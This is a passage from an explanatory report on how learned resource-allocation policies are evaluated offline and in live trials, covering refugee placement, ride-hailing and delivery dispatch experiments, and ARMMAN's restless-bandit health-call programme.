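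Bastani and colleagues also built an artificial refugee-placement problem in which no placement policy could raise expected employment. Model-based evaluation still produced estimated gains of around 60%. The method is common. Of 55 papers they identified in the journal *Management Science* that reported gains from such policies, 53 used it.

The *doubly robust* estimate starts with the model's predictions and uses weighted records to correct them. For single decisions with reward $r_i$ and weight $w_i$, it is

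$$\hat V_{\text{DR}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\hat Q\big(s_i,\pi_{\text{new}}(s_i)\big) + w_i\big(r_i-\hat Q(s_i,a_i)\big)\Big]$$

where $\hat Q(s,a)$ is the predicted reward and $\pi_{\text{new}}(s)$ is the new policy's choice. If a model wrongly predicts 15 for every trip to zone B, the correction from the earlier records is [50 × 2 × (8 − 15) + 10 × 10 × (16 − 15)]/200 = −3, which brings the estimate back to 12. With enough data the method gives the right answer if either the model or the recorded probabilities are correct. A good model also reduces the variance, because the weights then multiply only its errors.

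Researchers who had proposed algorithmic refugee placement in 2018 used these methods to answer the criticism. In *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*, Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026) re-evaluated their original placements for the United States. The model had predicted a gain of 13.2 percentage points in employment. The doubly robust estimate was 9.6 points and the importance sampling estimate was 14.2, so they found no sign that the model was consistently too optimistic. However, the doubly robust 95% confidence interval ran from −4.5 to 23.6 points, so these records alone could not rule out that the policy had no effect on employment or slightly reduced it.

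### What city records leave out

All these methods work best when the old policy chose partly at random, which many city rules don't do. If a dispatcher always sent the nearest car, every other car had a probability of zero, and calculating the ratio for those cars would mean dividing by zero. A model can still estimate what would happen if the second-nearest car were sent, but there is no recorded outcome to correct the estimate.

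Human dispatchers vary their choices more, often for reasons that nobody writes down. If they send their most experienced ambulance crews to the calls that sound worst, the records will show more deaths among those crews' patients. A policy that learns from these records may then avoid the most experienced crews. Gazi and colleagues stress that such unmeasured causes become crucial when analysts don't know how the old decisions were made.

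Off-policy evaluation also usually assumes that one person's assignment does not affect another's outcome. In dispatch it nearly always does, because a car sent to one passenger is unavailable to the next. *Unraveling the Interplay between Carryover Effects and Reward Autocorrelations in Switchback Experiments* (2024) adds that a dispatch policy changes where drivers are, which affects later trips. If analysts evaluate each assignment separately, they could credit the new policy with using the same well-placed car several times. They could instead treat the whole city's assignments as one action, but ten drivers and ten orders can be paired in 3,628,800 ways, so the records would almost never contain the set of pairs the new policy would pick.

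Dispatch records contain no outcomes for many of the choices the system could have made. In the data behind *GenMatch*, for example, if the platform never offered an order to a driver, there is no record of whether the driver would have accepted it or the passenger would have cancelled. Coverage is also thin. *Decision Intelligence for Two-sided Marketplaces* (Qin, Shi and Zhu, 2025) reports that when analysts divide a city into small areas, more than 90% of the flows between them show no demand, and some of those zeros may reflect people who stopped requesting rides.

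Even a complete record may not reflect a city's current conditions. Reweighting the data corrects for a change of policy, but not for changes in the city itself, such as a factory closing after the data was recorded.

### Offline estimates against live results

Few published studies have compared an offline estimate of an allocation policy's results with what happened when the policy ran. The most careful comparison comes from refugee placement in Switzerland, where an algorithm predicts employment from past records and then optimises placements. Although the algorithm does not use reinforcement learning, judging it before use also means relying on records of decisions made under a different policy.

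*AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2026) tracks 2,000 cases that the Swiss migration authority placed between 2020 and 2023. For each case, placement officers received either the algorithm's choice of canton or one drawn at random under the same quotas, without knowing which. A 2018 study had estimated from records that optimised placement would raise employment in the third year by 11 percentage points, from 15% to 26%. In the trial, the algorithm's placements raised employment after three years by 4.6 points (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 8.5).

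Much of that gap arose because the authority deployed a different policy than the one estimated earlier. The 2018 calculation placed a whole year's arrivals at once, without nationality quotas and with more information about each person. The real system had to place each case without information about who would arrive next. An offline estimate for an unconstrained policy can therefore be a poor forecast of how a constrained one will perform, even if the statistics are sound.

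The trial also compared the deployed policy's results with its model's predictions. For people placed in 2022 and 2023, the model predicted a gain of 3.0 percentage points in time spent in work over three years, and the trial measured 3.9. For those placed in 2020 and 2021, the model also predicted a gain, but the measured effects were indistinguishable from zero. Bansak and colleagues attribute this to the pandemic, which changed the labour market after the training data ended. The authority retrained the models about every three months, but this probably helped less than it sounds because a three-year outcome takes three years to observe.

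The closest comparison for dispatch uses a simulator that replays real data, so it is not strictly off-policy evaluation. Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues tested DiDi's learned policy offline and then live in two of the same cities, comparing it each time with a method that ignores future earnings.

| City and measure | Change in offline replay | Change in live test |
|---|---|---|
| City I, driver income | +4.3% | +2.0% |
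| City I, share of requests completed | +3.6% | +0.3% |
| City I, share of requests accepted | +7.1% | +0.1% |
| City II, driver income | +1.4% | +1.3% |
| City II, share of requests completed | +1.6% | +0.7% |
| City II, share of requests accepted | +3.5% | +0.5% |

Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues consider the simulation fairly realistic because every change had the same direction in the simulated and live tests. That seems generous for City I, where the simulation overstated the improvement in completed requests, the measure that matters most to passengers, by a factor of about 14. The live version was more limited and ran under business rules tuned for the old method, which may explain part of the difference. Another likely cause is that the engineers had tuned the policy's weights in the same simulation, so its errors could have inflated the simulated improvement. The team ran no offline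 test for two smaller cities where the share of completed requests later fell by about 1% in the live test.

Offline estimates may be better at ranking policies than at predicting the size of a gain. *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods* (Konishi and Ushiku, 2026) finds that a live test can pick the worse of two algorithms more often than an offline comparison does. Offline, both estimates come from the same records, so an unusually wet week that inflates one by 3 points may inflate the other by about as much, leaving the difference between them nearly unchanged. In a live test, each algorithm has its own group of users, so chance differences between the groups add error to the comparison. But an offline comparison can still be wrong when an error favours only one policy, such as an overestimate for a zone that only the new policy uses.

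### Better records and more cautious estimates

The surest remedy is to have the old policy make some choices at random and record the probabilities, as DoorDash did in a small share of its regions. Suppose a dispatcher picks at random among five suitable drivers on 5% of orders. Each driver other than the usual choice has a 1% chance of being picked for any given order. Out of 100,000 orders, each alternative gets about 1,000 records, each with a weight of 100. An ambulance service could hardly send a distant crew at random. It could randomise between two crews whose arrival times differ by seconds, but it would then learn only about choices of that kind.

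When new data are unavailable, *sensitivity analysis* shows how much an estimate depends on assumptions that nobody can check. In the American refugee data, officials' past assignment probabilities were uncertain, and some locations had received less than 1% of people. Bansak and colleagues therefore calculated the probabilities in two ways, each with and without pooling the small locations. Across the four versions, the doubly robust estimate of the gain ranged from 9.6 to 17.5 points. To account for changes in the city itself, Gazi and colleagues describe building several versions of a simulator from the same records, each with different assumptions about how the next deployment might differ.

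Analysts can also apply the theory section's pessimism to whole policies, judging each one by the low end of its confidence interval. This protects against choosing a policy whose estimate is high by chance, but the interval covers only sampling error, not later changes in conditions such as a pandemic.

### From an offline pass to a limited trial

Some companies already use offline evaluation to decide which policies to test live. *Contextual Bandit Applications in Customer Support Bot* (2021) describes a team that let a new policy into a live experiment only if its estimated reward was higher than the old policy's and the variance was low. *Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments* (2026) uses doubly robust estimates as a coarse screen for candidate policies. *A Causal Approach for Business Optimization* (2022) describes a randomised trial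 at an online marketplace that followed a favourable offline estimate. The trial needed far fewer live decisions than learning a policy from scratch.

For a city, passing an offline evaluation can likewise justify a limited trial with safeguards and a quick way to return to the baseline controller. It doesn't justify releasing the policy everywhere, partly because the usable data include very few records of rare harms or small districts. Suppose a service has 10,000 recorded decisions, and the old policy chose what the new policy would choose in 5% of them, leaving about 500 usable records. If none of those involved a serious harm, the true rate could still be 0.6%, or 60 cases a day in a service that makes 10,000 decisions daily. A district with 1% of the requests would contribute about five records, too few to tell whether its residents would wait longer.

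An open-loop test, such as the one engineers ran in Tennessee, can reveal faulty inputs and strange choices under current conditions. But the policy's decisions are not carried out, so the test cannot show how drivers and patients would respond to them or how queues would change.

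## Live experiments on ride and delivery platforms

A live trial lets a new policy's decisions take effect, so it can show how passengers and drivers respond. Ride and delivery companies have run the largest live trials of learned allocation policies. The results are hard to interpret because customers on these platforms share the same drivers, and a policy can help one customer by making service worse for another.

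### Splitting the passengers

Companies usually test a change to an app with an A/B test, in which they assign users at random to the old or new version and compare the results. This works when one user's version doesn't affect other users. King (2022), in *Determining the best way to route drivers for ridesharing via reinforcement learning*, gives the example of a search engine, where showing one person a different ranking shouldn't change what another person clicks. In dispatch, one user's version does affect other users.

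Suppose ten drivers are available for twenty requests, and the company applies a new dispatch rule to half of the requests. The rule secures drivers faster, so the ten treated passengers get seven drivers and the other ten passengers get three. The test shows a gain of four trips. But ten drivers can serve only ten requests, so applying the rule to everyone would produce ten trips, the same number as without it. Without the rule, each group would have had about five drivers, so the apparent gain of four combines two extra trips for the treated group with two trips lost by the untreated group.

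This is an example of *interference*, which occurs when the treatment of one person or area changes outcomes for others in the experiment. *Reducing Marketplace Interference Bias Via Shadow Prices* (2022) proves that, in its model, a test that splits users systematically overestimates the effect if the change helps every type of user or hurts every type. In a pricing experiment on the lodging site Airbnb, *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments* (2020) found that interference made up at least 32.6% of the estimated effect. *Interference, Bias, and Variance in Two-Sided Marketplace Experimentation* (2021) cites earlier studies in which the bias was as large as the true effect.

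The best way to split a market for an experiment depends on which side is scarce. Johari and Li (2020), in *Experimental Design in Two-Sided Platforms*, show that splitting customers gives the right answer when supply is plentiful, because customers aren't competing for it. When supply is very scarce, splitting the supply side gives the right answer. A city can move from one condition to the other between midday and rush hour, so neither split would be reliable all day. Johari and Li propose randomising both sides at once. For small effects, *The Double Diagonal Estimator* (2026) proves that the simplest estimate from such a design is too high and the paper's own estimate is too low, so the true effect would lie between them.

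These methods suit changes that apply to a particular customer or listing, such as a price. A dispatch policy moves cars that everybody uses, which can bias the result in the opposite direction. Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* that if Lyft's learned policy spread drivers better across a city, passengers under the old policy would benefit too, and the comparison would understate the improvement. At DiDi, Qin and colleagues concluded that two dispatch policies cannot properly run in one city at the same time, because the platform would inevitably match orders from one group with drivers from the other.

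### Switching the whole city

In a *switchback experiment*, whole areas are randomly assigned the old or new policy for each short block of time. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao, 2020) describes this as treating the city as a single unit. In the example, all twenty passengers would get the new rule in one hour and the old rule in another. Both hours would produce ten trips, so the false gain would disappear.

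Switchbacks have their own problem, *carryover*, in which one block's policy affects the results of the next. Suppose a new policy would raise completed trips by 3% if it ran permanently. The gain builds evenly over the first two hours, as drivers end up in better places, and fades evenly over the two hours after the company switches the policy off. With alternating three-hour blocks, completed trips rise by an average of 2% in the new policy's blocks and 1% in the old policy's blocks, which begin with well-placed drivers. The measured difference is 1%, a third of the true effect.

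Carryover can also hide harm. For example, a policy might complete four extra trips per block by sending drivers to remote places, but leave them so far from new requests that the next block loses five trips. In permanent use, every block would gain four trips and lose five, a net loss of one trip per block. In an alternating trial, the new policy's blocks would gain four trips and the old policy's blocks would lose five, so the new policy would appear to be nine trips per block better.

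Engineers can discard the data recorded just after each switch. In the 3% example, dropping the first two hours of every block gives the right answer but discards two-thirds of the data. Random switching leaves even less usable data. Bojinov and colleagues use the example of a two-week trial with 336 one-hour periods. If a coin toss picks the policy each hour and effects last two hours, an hour is free of carryover from the other policy only when the same policy ran in that hour and the two before it. That happens a quarter of the time, leaving about 84 usable hours. Bojinov and colleagues work out how to choose switching times that reduce this waste. Day-long blocks would mostly avoid carryover, but a two-week trial would have only 14 of them, and Qin and colleagues warn that engineers would then have to account for differences between days.

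In most trials, researchers simply assume how long carryover lasts. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) offers a way to check this assumption, but its tests give only a lower bound. For example, they can show that effects last at least two hours, but not that they have ended after three. According to *A Two-armed Bandit Framework for A/B Testing* (2025), new dispatch policies often improve results by only 0.5% to 2%, and trials typically last a few weeks. Effects this small are hard to detect in that time, whether they are improvements or harms.

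### DoorDash's five multipliers

The most fully reported recent trial is DoorDash's, which Wu and colleagues published in June 2026. The policy only picks one of five multipliers (0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 or 1.2) for each store's weight on delivery speed, and it makes a new choice roughly every 20 seconds. Its network is tiny, with about 420 adjustable numbers and three inputs: the store's outstanding deliveries, the local pressure on courier supply, and the typical time couriers wait at the store.

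DoorDash collected the training data by running the random exploration described earlier in about 20 of its 4,000 regions (0.5%) at a time, with a new set of regions drawn every two hours. The two rounds produced roughly 3.5 million records. The first round, which was fully random, produced several hundred thousand for each multiplier. This is much better coverage than ordinary dispatch records provide, but the records span only about four days, too short a period to include much unusual weather or demand.

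The engineers then trained the policy on these records with a conservative method, a form of the pessimism described in the theory section. For each record, in which the system took action $a$ in situation $s$, training adds a penalty proportional to

$$\log \sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')} - Q(s,a)$$

Here $Q$ is the estimated value of a multiplier, and the sum runs over all five. If every estimate is 0, the penalty is $\log 5$, or about 1.6. If the estimate for one multiplier rises to 3 while the record shows that the system used a different one, the penalty rises to about 3.2. Training therefore lowers high estimates unless the records support them.

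The reward is the negative of a weighted sum of two regional averages: the time from order to delivery and the courier's extra time compared with a direct trip. Wu and colleagues set the weight on delivery time to 0.9 because this produced a mix of multipliers that didn't lean heavily towards either batching or speed. That is a sensible engineering reason, but it doesn't establish how much a minute of a customer's time should count relative to a minute of a courier's. Like the queue rewards for traffic signals, this reward also doesn't account for how delay is divided among people.

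The discount factor is 0.99, which gives a planning horizon of about 100 decisions, or 33 minutes, about as long as an average delivery. Training therefore gives little weight to anything that happens much later, such as a customer who stops ordering.

In the live trial, DoorDash randomly assigned each of about 4,000 regions to the old or new weights every two hours for two weeks. This gave about 670,000 combinations of region and time block, enough to detect very small effects. The table shows the effects after a statistical adjustment that reduces chance differences between the groups. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the policy had no effect.

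| Measure | Average under old weights, all day | Effect, all day | p-value | Effect, dinner | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courier's active time per delivery | 1,163.0 s | −1.261 s | 0.019 | −1.289 s | 0.042 |
| Courier's wait at the store | 277.1 s | −0.856 s | 0.004 | −1.030 s | 0.041 |
| Share of orders batched | 47.52% | +0.495 points | below 0.001 | +0.600 points | 0.010 |
| Time from order to delivery | 1,956.0 s | +0.972 s | 0.264 | +0.869 s | 0.633 |
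| Share of deliveries 20 minutes late | 2.09% | −0.012 points | 0.237 | −0.037 points | 0.040 |

Couriers spent about 1.3 seconds less on a delivery that takes 1,163 seconds, a saving of 0.1%. A courier who makes 20 deliveries a day would save about 25 seconds. A million deliveries would save the company about 350 hours of courier time, so the change can be worthwhile even though no individual courier would notice it.

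Some of the smaller effects may be due to chance. The table contains ten tests, and if the policy did nothing and the tests were independent, the probability of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 40%. A strict correction divides the threshold by ten, to 0.005. Only the all-day results for batching and waiting at the store would then be significant, which excludes the improvement in lateness at dinner.

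Interference can still occur at the borders between regions. A courier can pick up an order in a region with the new weights and end the trip in a neighbouring region with the old ones.

### What "no significant harm" rules out

Wu and colleagues conclude that the policy saved courier time without degrading delivery quality, because the changes in all-day delivery time and lateness were not statistically significant. But a non-significant result can also mean that the trial was too small to detect harm. Deliveries took 0.972 seconds longer on average. With ten times as much data, the same difference would have had a p-value below 0.001, making it a small but statistically significant slowdown.

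The 95% confidence interval for the change in delivery time, calculated from the p-value, runs from about 0.7 seconds faster to 2.7 seconds slower. The trial therefore gives good evidence against a large average delay. For all-day lateness, the upper end of the interval is an increase of about 0.008 percentage points, or 8 more late deliveries in every 100,000. The claim of no serious harm is well supported for these two averages.

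The averages show much less about how any harm is distributed. An average delay of 2.7 seconds could mean that everybody waits 2.7 seconds longer, or that 1% of customers wait four and a half minutes longer. The share of late deliveries would reflect those longer waits only where a delivery passed the 20-minute mark.

Separate results for small areas would be much less certain. For a group of 40 regions, 1% of the total, the margin of error would be about ten times as wide, or roughly 17 seconds either way, if those regions are typical in size and variability. A real slowdown of 15 seconds there could easily go undetected.

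DoorDash could have made the claim stronger by declaring before the trial that an average delay of more than 3 seconds was unacceptable. The interval would then have shown that the policy met this standard. Statisticians call this a *non-inferiority test*. It requires the company to show that harm is small, whereas an ordinary test lets a company report no significant harm simply because its trial was short. Each vulnerable group would need its own limit and enough data to test it.

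DoorDash also monitored cancellations and carryover during the trial but did not publish the figures. It still tracks the daily mix of multipliers and the pressure on courier supply. Engineers could tell from a sudden shift in either that conditions had changed, but not whether customers or couriers were worse off. Wu and colleagues recommend monitoring couriers' workload and regional differences, and setting criteria for rolling back the policy.

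### Uber's accuracy check

Uber's *Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Marketplace Balance*, published in July 2025, describes a learned value function that guides matching in more than 400 cities. The training data include drivers' idle time, which is assigned a reward of zero. Without this idle time, the model would learn only from completed trips and would overrate places where drivers get stuck waiting.

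Uber retrains the model every week and checks its accuracy continuously by grouping its predictions into broad areas and time periods and comparing them with what drivers went on to earn on average. If accuracy drops, the matching system automatically uses the learned signal less often. This helps guard against demand shift because the system can respond before the next retraining, without waiting for an engineer to notice the problem. Uber considers this safeguard critical to running the system in so many cities.

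The check is much worse at detecting neglect. If the system steers cars away from a district and people there stop opening the app, drivers in the district earn little, as the model predicts, so the check passes. The check can also miss an error in one neighbourhood when it averages over a larger area.

In a series of switchback experiments at Uber, driver earnings rose by 0.52%, or about a dollar for a driver who earns $200 a day, and rider cancellations fell by 2.2%. Uber gives no p-values or confidence intervals, and no results for individual cities or districts. District results matter because Uber designed the system to rate trips lower if they end in what it calls "dead-end locations". A passenger going home to such a place may therefore wait longer, even while cancellations fall across the city.

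### Lyft's online learner

Lyft began its project in early 2020, when the pandemic had upset the balance between riders and drivers, and launched the system everywhere in late 2021. Azagirre and colleagues wanted a policy that could adapt to such shocks, so its value estimates change while the service runs. The estimate for a place drops slightly for every four seconds a driver stays idle there. The engineers used a weighted sum of factors such as area, time and vehicle type because they considered a deep neural network not transparent enough for such a critical component.

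An early version left out some complications of the real service and recommended poor matches in a fair number of cases. Simplified models leave out details of real dispatch, such as drivers who are assigned their next passenger before dropping off the current one.

Lyft's switchback experiments compared policies in paired time blocks. In the simplified version that Azagirre and colleagues describe, Lyft randomly picks a policy for one hour in each region and uses the other policy for the next hour. The second week reverses the schedule, so Monday at 8 a.m. appears once under each policy. This prevents the busiest hours from falling mostly under one policy. Lyft also discarded data from just before and just after each switch. Because most measures took two to three hours to settle, Lyft needed blocks of more than four hours to measure the full effect. These blocks were unusually long for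 the company and required longer experiments.

During the trials, the share of requests for which Lyft could find no driver fell by 13%, so if 5 requests in 100 had gone unserved before, about 4.4 would under the new policy. Rider cancellations fell by 3%, and the share of rides with five-star ratings rose by 1%. Of the main results these companies reported, the fall in unserved requests comes closest to measuring loss of service. The paper reports improvements in both the dense regions and the smaller, sparser ones, but it gives only combined figures, without confidence intervals.

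Lyft's policy adapted to one surge in demand, on New Year's Eve in Miami. The estimated value of a driver rose above the previous week's level when drivers were scarce and returned to it several days later. The estimates moved in the right direction, but this doesn't show whether passengers fared better than they would have under the old policy.

### DiDi's 1.3% and 5.3%

DiDi tested its online learner for two weeks in five cities, switching between policies every three hours. Driver income rose by 1.3% on average. Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues weighted this average by the number of calls, so the two smallest cities, with 5% of the calls, hardly affected it. In one of them, driver income fell by 0.7%. The share of requests completed fell in both, by 0.8% and 1.1%.

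When each city counts equally, the gain in income shrinks to 0.6%, and the share of completed requests falls by 0.1% instead of rising by 0.4% as in the weighted average. Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues suspect that looking ahead helps little where drivers and passengers are sparse. They give no confidence intervals, so the losses could also be due to chance. A city deciding whether to allow such a policy should still look at results from places of its own size.

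DiDi then launched the policy fully in one major city in late December 2021 and reported an improvement of 5.3%. Because the old policy was no longer running in that city, the researchers used 36 other cities to estimate what would have happened without the launch. The method gives more weight to cities whose earlier trends resemble those of the launch city, then compares the launch city's change with the weighted change in the others. If the launch city's score rose from 100 to 108 while the weighted score of the others rose from 90 to 92.7, the estimated effect would be 8 − 2.7 = 5.3.

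Carryover may explain part of the gap between the two figures. Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues say that switching back and forth usually underestimates long-term effects. In the earlier 3% example, three-hour blocks captured only a third of the true gain. The restrictions on the trial version may also have lowered its result.

But the two figures also measure different things. The 1.3% is the average rise in driver income across five cities, while the 5.3% is a change in an undisclosed mixture of performance measures in a single city. Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues acknowledge that seasonal changes may have contributed to the 5.3%, and the launch came during the holidays. Any other change in that city at the time, such as a new driver bonus, could also have affected the estimate. The 1.3% is therefore the more reliable figure for the policy's short-term effect, and the 5.3% does not show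 that the long-term effect is four times as big.

In simulations, DiDi used a mechanism meant to limit cancellations by removing matches that were unlikely to lead to a completed trip. The mechanism adjusted its threshold according to current results, but DiDi's infrastructure had no simple way to supply those results in real time, and the mechanism never reached large-scale use. When a company reports simulated results with a safeguard in place, it is worth checking whether the live system has it too.

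DiDi has since improved its ordinary dispatch system. In replays of recent data from three cities, *GenMatch* found that the 2022 learner completed 0.5–0.7% fewer requests than the company's current production pipeline. The paper's own system learns from completed trips without reinforcement learning. In a live trial with one-hour blocks, it raised the share of completed requests by 3.9%. It automatically returns control to the older system after a timeout, a failure or a malformed output, but a bad assignment in the correct format would not trigger this fallback.

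### An incomplete reward with real passengers

The earlier evidence on reward misspecification came mostly from simulators. *EXHOLD* (Liu, Wan and Lu, 2026) adds some evidence from live service at DiDi in Brazil. The system it describes decides whether to offer a possible match immediately or hold it briefly in case a better one appears. It uses a contextual bandit, a simpler relative of reinforcement learning that chooses an action for the current situation without planning later ones.

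The learned part of the system sorts each pairing of driver and passenger into a tier according to how badly the match is likely to turn out. A fixed table then sets how long to hold matches in each tier. Engineers compute the table under the constraint that it holds no more than about 1% of the matches that would have led to completed trips. People can review the table and quickly restore an earlier version. The system also raises an alarm if the mix of tiers changes abruptly.

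The trial ran in five cities for 21 days, from December 2025 to January 2026, and alternated policies every 30 minutes. Trip completions rose by 0.49% and driver income by 0.50%, both statistically significant. Passenger cancellations fell by about 2%, both before and after a driver accepted the trip. The researchers also ran versions with parts of the reward removed.

| Reward | Change in completion rate | Change in driver income |
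|---|---|---|
| Full reward | +0.49% | +0.50% |
| Without the adjustment that discourages needless holding | −0.47% | +0.03% |
| Without the waiting-time term | +0.07% | −0.29% |
| Without either | −1.76% | −1.85% |

Removing the adjustment for needless holding turned a gain in completed trips into a loss, while driver income barely changed. A company that monitored only driver income would have missed the harm to passengers. The paper gives no confidence intervals for these versions, but the drop without either term is more than three times the full system's gain. Real passengers lost trips during these tests.

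Holding is more common late at night, early in the morning and in areas with few orders. Liu and colleagues consider this sensible because matches are more likely to go wrong under these conditions. But the extra delay therefore falls more often on people who may have few other ways to get home. The paper reports gains in all five cities and in both peak and off-peak hours, but no separate results for quiet areas at night.

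### Drivers' hours, quiet districts and rare shocks

These trials mainly measured how well the market worked, using income, cancellations, completed trips and delivery times. Some of these measures concern loss of service, but none of the published results covers crashes or drivers' total working hours.

Higher earnings could reflect longer hours. If drivers earned 0.52% more but worked 1% longer, their hourly pay would fall by about 0.5%, and they might be more tired. Uber reports the change in earnings but not the change in hours. DoorDash measures the time spent on each delivery, which does not show how long a courier works or how many deliveries they make in a day.

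Crashes are hard to study in trials of this length. Suppose one trip in a million ends in a serious injury. DiDi's trial covered about 12 million calls, roughly half under each policy, so at most about six such injuries would be expected under each. If the new policy raised the number to nine, the difference could easily be due to chance. Companies could measure warning signs that occur more often, such as hard braking or long shifts without a break, but they would need to show that these predict crashes.

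Switchback experiments are particularly poor at detecting gradual neglect, because the same people experience both policies. If a month of long waits under the new policy leads residents of a district to delete the app, their requests also disappear from the periods when the old policy runs. Demand falls equally under both policies, so the comparison shows no difference. A company could detect this by keeping some cities on the old policy for a year and comparing how many residents still use the service there and in cities on the new policy.

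A trial is likely to miss rare shocks. If an event disrupts a city in one week out of fifty, a two-week trial has about a 4% chance of including it. King describes a method that detected a better dispatch policy on day 12 of a planned 14. Stopping then would have spared passengers two more days of the worse policy, which is a benefit when the evidence concerns average income, but it would have left even less time to observe rare harms.

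The pandemic motivated Lyft's design, but the trials took place in 2021, when ridership was recovering from the initial collapse in demand. The trials included unusual conditions, which is some evidence that the policy is resilient, but it is unknown how it would have behaved in March 2020.

The companies ran all of these trials themselves, and their staff wrote or co-wrote the reports. They had good reason to measure income and cancellations accurately, since they would lose money if income or completed trips fell. They had less reason to look for harm in a small, unprofitable district. Each report describes a system that the company went on to use, so policies that failed their trials may be missing from the public record. DiDi's researchers deserve some credit for publishing the losses in small cities and the failed versions of the reward. But the cities are anonymous and the records are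 private, so outsiders can't check whether the same neighbourhoods lost service each time.

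## Live trials in health and other public services

Public-health programmes have also run live trials of learned policies for allocating scarce staff time or laboratory capacity. Much of the evidence comes from ARMMAN, an Indian nonprofit that sends recorded health messages to the phones of pregnant women and new mothers in Mumbai, Pune and other places. About 90% of the women live below the international poverty line, and roughly 22% drop out within three months. Health workers phone some of the women to encourage them to keep listening. *Finite-Horizon Single-Pull Restless Bandits* (2025) reports that the programme had 200,000 women enrolled at a time and staff for only 1,000 calls a week. At that rate, calling everyone once would take almost four years, but the messages stop when the child turns one.

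### Ranking mothers for a phone call

A *restless bandit* is a model for choosing which few of many people to help each round while everyone's condition keeps changing. It is "restless" because a mother may start or stop listening to messages even if nobody calls her. *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Mate, Madaan and colleagues, 2021) counts a mother as engaged in a given week if she listens to at least one message for more than 30 seconds, and the reward is the number of engaged mothers. Each mother has four probabilities of being engaged next week, one for each combination of whether she is engaged now and whether she gets a call.

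Finding the best schedule for thousands of women takes too much computation, so the programme ranks them by a shortcut called the *Whittle index*. A mother's index is the smallest extra reward, given to the planner for every week it doesn't call her, that would make calling her and not calling her equally good. Each week, staff call the women with the highest indices.

In a simplified case, calls help only mothers who have stopped listening, and a mother who is listening has a 90% chance of listening again next week. Let $p$ be the chance that a mother who has stopped comes back without a call, and $q$ the chance with one. If $D$ is the long-run advantage of having her engaged now, then $D = 1 + \gamma(0.9 - p)D$, and the index is

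$$W = \gamma\,(q-p)\,D = \frac{\gamma\,(q-p)}{1-\gamma\,(0.9-p)}$$

| Mother, not currently listening | Chance of returning without a call | Chance with a call | Index when $\gamma$ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 40% | 0.96 |
| B | 60% | 90% | 0.37 |
| C | 2% | 5% | 0.13 |

A call raises the chance by 30 percentage points for both A and B, so a policy that looked only one week ahead would treat them alike. The index ranks A higher because B would probably come back anyway. In simulations by Mate and colleagues, a policy that looked one week ahead sometimes did worse than choosing at random.

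Mother C is the most cut off of the three, but she ranks last because calls seldom work on her. As long as enough women like A keep enrolling, C will never get a call, even if every estimate is correct. A high-risk pregnancy would not move her up the list either, because the reward counts only listening.

The estimates are rough because few women in the records had ever received a call. Mate and colleagues sorted 4,238 earlier participants into 40 clusters by how they behaved when nobody called them, then used registration details such as age, education and income to assign new women to a cluster. A few clusters had no usable records of calls, so the researchers estimated the missing values with a rule of thumb, and C's 5% could be one of those estimates.

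### The 2021 field trial

Mate and colleagues randomly divided 23,003 women into three nearly equal groups. In the first, the restless bandit chose an average of 225 women a week for a call. In the second, staff called the same number in order of enrolment, a method known as round robin. ARMMAN initiated no calls to the third group. All the women still received the recorded messages, and the callers did not know which group a woman belonged to. The trial ran for seven weeks from 26 April 2021.

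The outcome was the total of weekly "engagement drops", meaning how many fewer women listened each week than at the start. If 100 women in a group listen at the start, 90 in the first week and 85 in the second, the total after two weeks is 10 + 15 = 25. The group without calls had 1,944 drops. Round robin prevented 101 (5.2%) and the restless bandit 622 (32.0%). With about 1,575 calls in each of the other two groups, that is roughly 0.4 extra weeks of listening per call under the bandit and 0.06 under round robin.

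The comparison between the bandit and no calls had a p-value of 0.044. The comparison with round robin, which tests the learned ranking itself, had a p-value of 0.098. Mate and colleagues count that as significant, but it is above the usual threshold of 0.05. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence that calls chosen this way help, but weaker evidence that the ranking works better than going down a simple list.

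Even these p-values need some caution. Whether a woman gets a call depends on who else is in her group, so the women's outcomes are not independent, although standard tests assume they are. *Improved Policy Evaluation for Randomized Trials of Algorithmic Resource Allocation* (Mate, Wilder and colleagues, 2023) describes the same difficulty. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Index-Based Treatment Allocation* (Boehmer, Nair and colleagues, 2024) compares the women whom the policy selected with those it would have selected in the control group, which usually more than halves the width of the confidence interval. It also reanalyses a later ARMMAN trial this way and finds that the trial's conclusions hold.

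The bandit got its results by concentrating the calls. In the first week it called only women who were not listening and chose them from four clusters, while round robin called women from 20. By week seven, 31.2% of those women were listening, compared with 13.7% of the non-listeners round robin had called.

### SAHELI and the women it passed over

In April 2022, ARMMAN began using the system every week, under the name SAHELI. Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *Decisions and Deployment*, report that it benefited more than 350,000 mothers before the project ended in summer 2025. At 1,000 calls a week, staff could have phoned at most about half that number, so the total presumably includes women the system ranked but nobody called.

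The earlier *Expanding impact of mobile health programs* (Verma, Singh and colleagues, 2023) compares 5,000 women served by SAHELI with an equally large holdout group that got no live calls, matched on initial engagement and demographics. Over three months, the SAHELI group had 328 fewer engagement drops than the holdout group's 1,075, a reduction of 30.5%, which is close to the trial result. The average gain in listening time over the whole period was only about 12 seconds per woman, counting women in the SAHELI group who got no call, and 39 seconds among the quarter who had listened least beforehand. Both gains are shorter than a single message, which lasts one to two minutes.

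ARMMAN wanted the calls to favour poorer and less educated women, and on average they did. Women with little or no schooling made up 5.5% of those called and 2.8% of those enrolled. Almost 40% of the women called came from households earning 5,000 to 10,000 rupees a month, compared with around 30% of those enrolled.

These averages are based partly on guesses. For *Public Health Calls for/with AI*, Ismail, Thakkar and colleagues (2023) observed the programme, which they give a pseudonym, for six weeks. Two of the four researchers had also worked on SAHELI. The team found that hospital staff often estimated a family's income from the husband's job or from their own impression of the woman. The programme doesn't record caste or religion, partly to protect women from misuse of the data, so nobody can check directly whether the ranking neglects a caste or religious group.

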